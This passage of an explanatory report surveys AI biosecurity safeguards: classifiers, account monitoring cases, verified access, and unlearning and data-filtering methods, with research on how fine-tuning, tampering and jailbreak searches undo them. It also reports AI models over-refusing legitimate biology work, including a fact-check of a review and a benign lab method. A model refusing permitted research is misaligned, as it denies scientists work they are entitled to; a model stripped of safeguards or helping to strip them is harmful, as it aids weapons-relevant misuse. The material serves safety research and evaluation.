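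The attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model can give, and the weaker model improves too. By August 2026, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the model answering Fable 5's rerouted biology questions.

### The cost to biologists

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate biologists, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. That August, it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often.

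The reduction in refusals mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic also bills users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says this billing is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

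Two accounts from September 2026 show how refusals can affect researchers. Stephen Turner, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Virginia, had written a review of how AI developers test for biological risk. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner describes asking a group of Claude agents to check every claim and statistic in the review against the cited papers. This worked well until the subject matter triggered refusals from nearly every model Turner tried, and Turner finished the check by hand.

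The other account is *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. They asked several models to research a method for removing human cells from patient samples, so that laboratories can find the DNA of an infection more easily. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, the best of which scored higher than Opus 5. The test was a single question, which Quick both wrote and graded. Even so, users could get the information that Opus 5.5 withheld from a model that is free to download.

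Reports like these are compatible with a low average refusal rate. If professional biologists sent one query in every thousand, classifiers could refuse half of their queries and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues saw a sign of this when their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A developer choosing a classifier for a scientific product would need to know the refusal rate among scientists.

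### What account monitoring reveals

Account monitoring tracks who is sending requests and how the requests fit together over time, whereas a classifier evaluates a single conversation. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says that detection tools, staff and outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators then review it, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

This requires records, which many business customers don't want a supplier to keep. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. It softened this policy with the next version, announcing in *Made with Fable 5.1* a system in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer, by default, does any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention, which leaves investigators little history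 to examine.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the biologists intended harm, and it withheld the names of people, institutions and countries.

The first case began with a request for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Classifiers blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians while placing the work at a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers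 had set up a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. It also noticed that the labels on the researcher's data suggested the group had physical samples of the virus, which is stronger evidence of danger than any single question would be.

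The third account looked like one user but was a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Routing would not have prevented this, because Opus 5 is the model that receives biology requests rerouted from Fable 5.

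The last two cases involved state-supported research programmes on venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. In one case the user told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports, which emerged only because someone read the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it never had to establish what the research was for.

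Monitoring uncovered institutions, funding and middlemen that a classifier would have missed. The cases don't show how often monitoring fails, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and can only report what it caught. They also don't represent typical use. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

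### Verified access

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier cannot both permit useful research and prevent harm when the two look alike, so it vets users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for approved organisations. Biologists can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends this arrangement to a later model. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only US organisations could use it.

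Verified access gives a refused biologist a legitimate way to do the work, but it requires the provider to judge a person rather than a request, and credentials alone aren't enough for that. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, some at well-equipped institutions, so a programme must also judge the institution and the purpose. It must also prevent other people from using approved accounts. In one cybercrime case in the same report, criminals used a stolen customer key for about three weeks.

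### Why these layers fail once the weights are public

Classifiers, routing and account checks run on the developer's servers, so none of them comes with a downloaded model. This is true even of the linear probe. It takes the model's internal activity as input, but it is a separate formula, and someone who downloads the model has no reason to compute it.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but AISI reports that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. Davies described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

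A competitor can also copy a hosted model's capabilities without its safeguards, even if the model is never leaked or released, by training another model on enough of its answers. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the answers contain little about those subjects.

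## Suppressing a hazardous capability in a trained model

Any protection that stays with a downloaded model has to be in its weights. Refusal training puts some protection there, but it trains only the model's replies. Other methods train the activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to a reply. For each token, each layer of the model takes in a long list of these numbers, alters it and passes it to the next layer, and the last list determines the prediction. If training scrambles the lists for a passage about pathogens in an early enough layer, the later layers can't turn them into an answer.

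### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published the WMDP test together with a method for lowering a model's score on it, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The method starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other to minimise a loss with two terms. The first term covers the forget set:

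L_forget = E[(1/L_f) · Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²].

M_updated(t) is the vector of activations that the copy being trained produces for token t at a chosen layer, ℓ. The sum runs over the L_f tokens in a passage, and E is the average over passages. The vector u has the same number of entries as M_updated(t), each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is then scaled to length 1 and held fixed. The setting c determines the length of the target, c·u. The double bars denote length, so the loss is the squared distance between the activations and the target. As the loss falls, every token of hazardous text produces nearly the same long, meaningless vector.

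The second term covers the retain set:

L_retain = E[(1/L_r) · Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²].

M_frozen(t) is the frozen copy's activation for the same token, and L_r is the number of tokens in the passage. L_retain penalises any drift from the original model on ordinary text. The full loss is L = L_forget + α·L_retain, where α is the weight on L_retain.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 20, making the target (12, 16). If the activation for the word "tumbler" in a lockpicking manual was (3, −1), its forget loss would be 9² + 17² = 370. Training would move the activation towards the target until it was about six times as long as before. If the same training moved the activation for a word in an encyclopedia article from (2, 4) to (2, 5), the retain loss for that word would be 1.

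Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing such long activations. The direction seems to matter less, provided it stays the same. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a close variant of RMU that adds the random vector to the original activation. With one fixed vector, a model's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they drew a new vector at every step, the updates conflicted and the score fell only to 53.1%.

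RMU changes the weights of only three layers, ℓ and the two before it. Its forget set contains biology papers and passages from software repositories, but no WMDP questions, because Li and colleagues wanted the method to remove knowledge of a whole field using a limited sample of it. The table gives scores before and after RMU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench tests conversational ability.

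| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered the biology score most, to 43.8%, left the model with an MT-Bench score of 1.43. RMU also lowered the model's accuracy on 122 biology questions that the team had kept out of the public test because they were too sensitive. Accuracy on these questions was similar to WMDP accuracy both before and after unlearning.

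RMU did more damage in some subjects than the MMLU averages show. It preserved scores for college biology and computer science but greatly lowered those for virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to what it removed. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to their retain set, which was ordinary Wikipedia text and so included no examples of harmless virology. They had also collected harmless biology and security texts, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on them retaught the model what RMU was removing. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to the perturbation itself, which affects every feature of an activation alike, including those that harmless knowledge shares with hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would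 outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### The attacker RMU was meant to stop

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for hosted models, including those that customers can fine-tune. The provider applies RMU to each fine-tuned copy before the customer can use it, which would remove any hazardous capability that the customer's data had restored. They write that fine-tuning after unlearning "is not covered by our threat model" because the provider can always unlearn just before serving the model.

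Defense against this attacker depends on whether prompts can recover the knowledge. Li and colleagues searched automatically for jailbreaks on Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours. Two questions are a small sample, and the experiment left out the customer's fine-tuning, so it tested only the end of the sequence.

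Like repeated safety training, unlearning after every fine-tuning job may degrade the skills the customer paid for. A vaccine company that fine-tunes a model on virology papers could get back a model that is worse at virology. Li and colleagues propose giving approved users the original model.

Their paper claims that unlearning before an open-weight release limits what people can do with the model "out of the box", but concedes that it does not deal with relearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) later tested this limitation in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They recovered most of the supposedly removed capability, in part with a type of prompt attack that earlier work had reported as ineffective. Their attacker has the unlearned model's weights and also the original model, or an equivalent copy. They acknowledge that RMU assumes an attacker with neither,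 but defend the test as a way to learn whether the knowledge was removed from the weights.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the results than about which attacker to defend against. A provider that keeps the weights private and applies unlearning as the final training step can disregard the fine-tuning results but not the prompt attacks, while a developer about to publish the weights needs to consider both.

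### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from hazardous subjects to harmful answers of any kind. They argue that developers cannot list every way to phrase a harmful request, but that the model must pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer, whatever the phrasing, so training can disrupt those states. The forget data are harmful answers, usually without the requests that led to them, because a request might make the model refuse before it reached those states.

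RMU's random target works, but the team found it neither necessary nor the best choice, and c took a lot of tuning. Their main method, representation rerouting, pushes each harmful activation until it is at right angles to what it was in the original model. The loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_orig, h_new)),

where h_orig and h_new are the original and new activations for the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so training stops pushing once the activations are at right angles. A retain term, L_r, again measures the distance between old and new activations on harmless text. The total at step t of T is

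L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r.

At the start all the weight is on rerouting. By the end the two terms count equally.

Attacks on a refusal-trained Llama-3-8B succeeded 38.1% of the time on average before circuit breaking and 3.8% after. The rate for a Mistral model of similar size fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Llama's MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00.

One of the attacks in those averages alters the numbers that represent the prompt rather than its words, which requires access to the model's weights. Zou and colleagues call this threat model unrealistically strong and report success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for the two models. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and succeeded every time. Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to more ordinary attackers, but it shows that the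 original figures depended on how well the testers had tuned their attack.

### Latent adversarial training

A developer can also train a model against simulated tampering. In latent adversarial training, an automated adversary alters the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a specific goal. Let f be the earlier layers, which turn a prompt x into activations, and g the later layers, which turn activations into a reply. Let y be the reply the developer wants, ỹ the one they don't want, and ℒ the usual prediction loss. Each round has two steps:

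1. The adversary picks a change δ that minimises ℒ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the length of δ held below a limit.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower ℒ(g(f(x) + δ), y), with δ still in place.

When this is combined with RMU, the adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations just before the layer where RMU acts, choosing δ to make the model better at predicting the forget text. RMU must then misdirect activations that the adversary has already pushed towards the hazardous knowledge.

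In a relearning test, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the same two examples up to 20 times. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for methods without the adversary and 59.9% for methods with it. For RMU on WMDP biology, the score after relearning was 50.3% without the adversary and 43.0% with it. Each score is an average of three runs, and the difference of 7.3 points is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points. The adversary helped in all four comparisons, which covered two unlearning methods and two subjects, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Adding the adversary lowered RMU's MMLU score by 1.2 points. The technique was also hard to tune, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

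### Eight methods against eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared these methods under the same conditions. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept eight versions of each from different points in training, and added one published model, for 65 models in all. They then tried eleven attacks on each model, five that work through the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

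An "unlearning score" summarises how well each method works before any attack. It subtracts the drop in general ability from the drop in the WMDP biology score, then divides the result by how far the original model scored above guessing on WMDP. A perfect method would score 1. RMU lowered the WMDP score by 44 points and general ability by 6, and the original model was 45 points above guessing, so RMU scores (44 − 6)/45 = 0.84.

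| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology, no attack (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

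The two attack columns correspond to the two sides of the dispute over RMU. The prompt-attack column applies to a hosted model. Those attacks recovered only 2 points against circuit breaking and 8 against RMU, and some of them use the weights to search for a good prompt, which a customer could not do. The last column, for tampering, applies to open weights. Tampering brought the RMU model back 70% of the way to the original model's score, and the circuit-breaking model 91%. The three methods missing from the table ended at between 64% and 71%.

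These reversals took very little training. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, an earlier workshop version of the study, gave the limit as 50 steps. Tamper Attack Resistance, which trains models specifically to withstand fine-tuning, was the exception, but it left the model barely fluent in this experiment.

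Latent adversarial training did not help here. RMU ended at 64% with it and 57% without it, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had found that it helped. Che and colleagues used a different base model and many more examples in their attacks, and protection against retraining on two examples may not hold against retraining on 128.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests of this kind add substantial new information to the model, so a higher score might reflect new learning. Che and colleagues did fine-tune on biology papers in some of their attacks. But one training step is unlikely to teach a model enough biology to raise its score by 25 points, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights.

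The study is also useful to developers who never release weights, because testers can try only so many prompts and someone may later find a better one. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. A developer could therefore fine-tune a copy of a hosted model to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. All these results come from one base model.

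### Why retraining works so fast

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the directions in which activations vary. A few "dominant" directions account for most of the variation across texts, and many "minor" ones account for the rest. The researchers tracked Llama-3.1-8B through unlearning and retraining and found that unlearning had mostly moved activations along the dominant directions. Retraining often undid more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions.

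Under a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining undoes along direction k as roughly

1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. By the time an attacker has undone 95% of the change along a dominant direction, they have undone only 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

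Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant part of each activation before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the change into the minor directions. They tested it on RMU and on MLP Breaking, a relative of circuit breaking that makes the outputs of certain parts of each layer orthogonal to the originals. They also combined it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the training updates. To simulate an attack, they retrained the model on 80% of the forget set and tested for knowledge from the other 20%, which largely avoids Feng and colleagues' objection. The table gives WMDP accuracy before and after the attack.

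| Method | Biology, unlearned (%) | Biology, retrained (%) | Cybersecurity, unlearned (%) | Cybersecurity, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
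| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The original model scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity, so the last row is a large advance on RMU. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. In biology, adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the score after retraining by 29.1 points, and adding MCU lowered it by a further 3.3. Adding MCU to RMU alone made a difference of about one point.

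Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much a model's score rises after retraining. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut this rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Half of that reduction comes from the MCU model's higher starting score, because the model without MCU started at 20.2%, below chance.

The best combination also did little harm to the model's other capabilities, lowering its MMLU score only from 65.1% to about 64.5%. Plain RMU lowered it to 45.5% in the biology experiment, a much larger drop than in Li and colleagues' tests. The experiments cover models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. Their result therefore applies to people who retrain a model, and the developer of a hosted model can't assume that it also holds against jailbreak prompts.

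### Side effects of the target

A random target leaves a model incoherent on hazardous topics, so researchers have tried meaningful targets. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. The model still unlearned the hazardous knowledge, but it also acquired the corresponding behaviour on all other topics.

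With the refusal direction as the target, Llama-3-8B's WMDP score dropped from 58.7% to 31.8%, but the share of harmless test instructions it refused rose from 3.8% to 100%. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer who used MMLU to check for side effects would have missed the refusals. A second variant, which removes a concept from the activations, instead reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. A random vector changed refusal rates far less, which is one reason to use one despite the incoherence.

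### Unlearning or a sturdier refusal

Refusal training works like a classifier inside the model, and a jailbreak that evades it gives access to the capability behind it. RMU and circuit breaking interfere with the computation that produces the answer, so the model can't give the answer even when it doesn't refuse. This is the argument for calling them unlearning, and Zou and colleagues say these methods remove a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs".

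Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answers to WMDP questions from the activations of models treated with RMU, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from July 2024, describes the method as flooding the activations with "junk". In the note's experiments, clearing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. The researchers infer that a second, deeper mechanism keeps the rest out of reach.

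The opposing view is that such a model must still recognise hazardous text to scramble it. This recognition serves the same function as the classifier in refusal training, and a little fine-tuning can disable it. Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Dang and colleagues also accept that their variants may be "superficial masking".

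The second view fits the evidence better. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology would not regain most of it in 16 steps. RMU also fails to meet the looser definition of unlearning, which only requires a model to act as if it had never learned the material. A model that has never read about locks gives a fluent wrong answer when someone asks how to pick one, whereas a model treated with RMU may produce gibberish, so the user can tell that something is missing. Multiple-choice tests don't detect this difference, because both models score about 25%.

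The developer of a hosted model mostly needs refusals that withstand adversarial prompts, so it matters little whether a method is labeled knowledge removal or refusal. A developer who releases the weights should treat RMU and circuit breaking as forms of refusal and assume that anyone able to fine-tune the model can recover the capability.

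## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering aims to keep a model from learning hazardous material in the first place. If the model never learned the material, an attacker can't use fine-tuning to recover it and must teach it to the model instead. The protection depends on what the filter misses and how hard the excluded material is to teach.

### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

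For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same text. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of instructions.

The filter starts from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A language model processed about 15,000 of them and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. It then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The filter's developers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program searches every document for these terms, and a document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data. About 92% of the web documents passed this step.

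In the two-stage version of the filter, a small language model called ModernBERT reads the documents that the blocklist has flagged and classifies them. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some of these were scientific papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because a classifier trained only on papers would have worked poorly on the rest of the web. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and rejects the whole document if it gives any piece more than about a 1% chance of containing the unwanted knowledge.

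The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and much of the discarded material was harmless. On a set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the ones it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which often appear in ordinary medical writing.

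Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the text took 0.83% as much computing as training one model. The strong filter needs even less, because a keyword search doesn't require specialised chips. A gap in the filter is more expensive, because the developer has to train the model again. The project did its pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and its models were far smaller than those of the leading companies.

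### What the filtered models knew

The table gives scores for four of the models. For the first column, O'Brien and colleagues left out WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, the model rates each possible answer without being shown the others. Guessing would score 25% in both. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

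| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown (%) | WMDP biology, options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) | General average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. General ability hardly changed, and the two versions that used the classifier averaged slightly higher than the unfiltered model.

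A filter might also lower the score by removing exam-style documents, leaving the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on WMDP, so the gap remained, which suggests that filtering had reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

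The team also tried to teach the models false biology by adding inaccurate documents to the final phase of training. This did not protect the models any better than filtering alone, and on some tests it raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

### Two fine-tuning tests with different results

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They found no earlier test that used as many steps on models with at least a billion parameters. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with circuit breaking, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training methods. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might to adapt a model for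 its own use. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much faster attack on the model with the strong filter. The model passed 60% on WMDP biology after about 126 steps. This test differed from the earlier one in almost every respect. The paper mainly covers other defences, all of which also failed at some of the settings it tested.

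| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biology papers | 1,020 WMDP biology questions with their answers |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Examples per step | 16 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Test questions | WMDP questions chosen to limit guessing | 255 other WMDP questions, shortcuts included |

The 126 steps use six questions each, or 756 in total. That is less than one pass through the set and a tiny amount of data compared with 305 million tokens.

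The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, made a large difference. At the lower rate, the model rose from 40.8% to only 47.6% after all 510 steps. At three times that rate, it reached 61.8% in a quarter of the time. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between these two. An attacker can easily try several rates, so a result at one rate doesn't establish how long a safeguard will last.

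The choice of training data probably matters more. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the unfiltered model, which had read all the documents withheld from the filtered one, scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The filtered model did better than that after seeing 756 questions, so its score can't simply measure how much of the removed knowledge came back. Some of the rise probably comes from skill at this particular test, where always picking the longest answer is right 46% of the time. Some may be real knowledge, because questions on the same few topics overlap. Rosati and colleagues' results don't show how much each contributed.

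It is also hard to tell from the retest how much the filter slowed the attacker. An unprotected Llama-3.1-8B passed 60% after 10 steps at the higher rate, about a twelfth of the time the filtered model took. But Llama is a different model and started at 48.2%. The unfiltered version of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model would be a better comparison.

The tests assume attackers with different resources. O'Brien and colleagues assume an attacker who has a large collection of relevant papers and wants a model that has absorbed them. Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has expert-written questions and answers on exactly the topics of interest. A developer who quotes the 10,000-step figure should say which attacker it applies to.

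### Protein and genome models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences, but it has proved easy to undo in these models. A protein language model learns from strings of amino acids much as a text model learns from words. It predicts hidden parts of a sequence, and researchers use it for tasks such as estimating how a mutation changes what a protein does. Most developers release the weights. Filtering the data is simpler than with text because databases record which organism each sequence comes from.

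In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested how long this safeguard lasts. They trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on the full dataset and others on data without viral proteins.

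In one test, filtering removed about two thirds of the improvement that larger model size brought on viral proteins, and almost none of the improvement on other proteins. The test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 without the filter and by 0.231 with it.

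The losses behind these averages varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, most of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Mutation predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. This may be partly because the unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses and so had the most performance to lose there. Removing more data also brought diminishing returns. In a model with 650 million parameters, leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) had almost two thirds of the effect of leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

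When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, performance returned to the unfiltered level at every size. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing. Restoring only the mutation predictions cost about a third as much. The cost rose with model size, from around $15 at 650 million parameters, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But they trained each model only once, and ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models. Their tests measure predictions about viral proteins in general, and the team did not estimate how much harm a restored model could do.

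Studies of genome models, which are trained on DNA, support the same conclusion. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

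Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Without retraining a filtered model, they could read some of the relevant signals from its activations with a linear probe, which suggests that the filter had not removed everything it targeted. They conclude that filtering is not enough as the only safeguard.

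### Why access to the missing data matters most

The computing for these attacks costs little, whether the model works with text or with sequences. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 for an attacker who already has the dataset. Protein datasets are easy to get because most of the sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding them in their estimate.

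When an attacker trains the model on hazardous text, the data may be the most expensive part of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker an ideal dataset, the same collection of papers they had used to build the filter. The WMDP datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make, although they contain only proxy knowledge. Assembling really dangerous material could take more expertise, and people with that expertise need the model least. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to become the main obstacle for attackers, but they add that the link between the effort spent on a dataset and the harm it enables is poorly understood.

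Suppose a filter removes locksmiths' manuals from the training data. A burglar who has the manuals can fine-tune the model on them for a few dollars, but could also just read them. Without the manuals, the burglar has nothing useful to fine-tune the model on, although a model that can search the web may find them itself.

This reasoning works less well for sequences. A person can learn to pick locks from a manual but can't look at a protein sequence and see what a mutation will do. Someone who downloads viral sequences and retrains a protein model gains an ability that the sequences alone would not give them. Public data therefore weakens filtering more for sequence models than for text models.

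Data that the filter allows can also help an attacker a little. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead.

Their other results are more encouraging for anyone who controls data at its source. When the filter removed only some viral families, the model generally lost ability on those families and not on others. So a model seems to need data on a viral family to become good at it, and restricting that data could work even if everything else stays public. Restriction can't help with sequences that are already public, but it could apply to data laboratories have yet to publish.

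Lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier for attackers. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. But *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists removing safeguards from open biological models among the tasks that AI systems can now help with. GovAI says that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

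### Filtering tokens instead of documents

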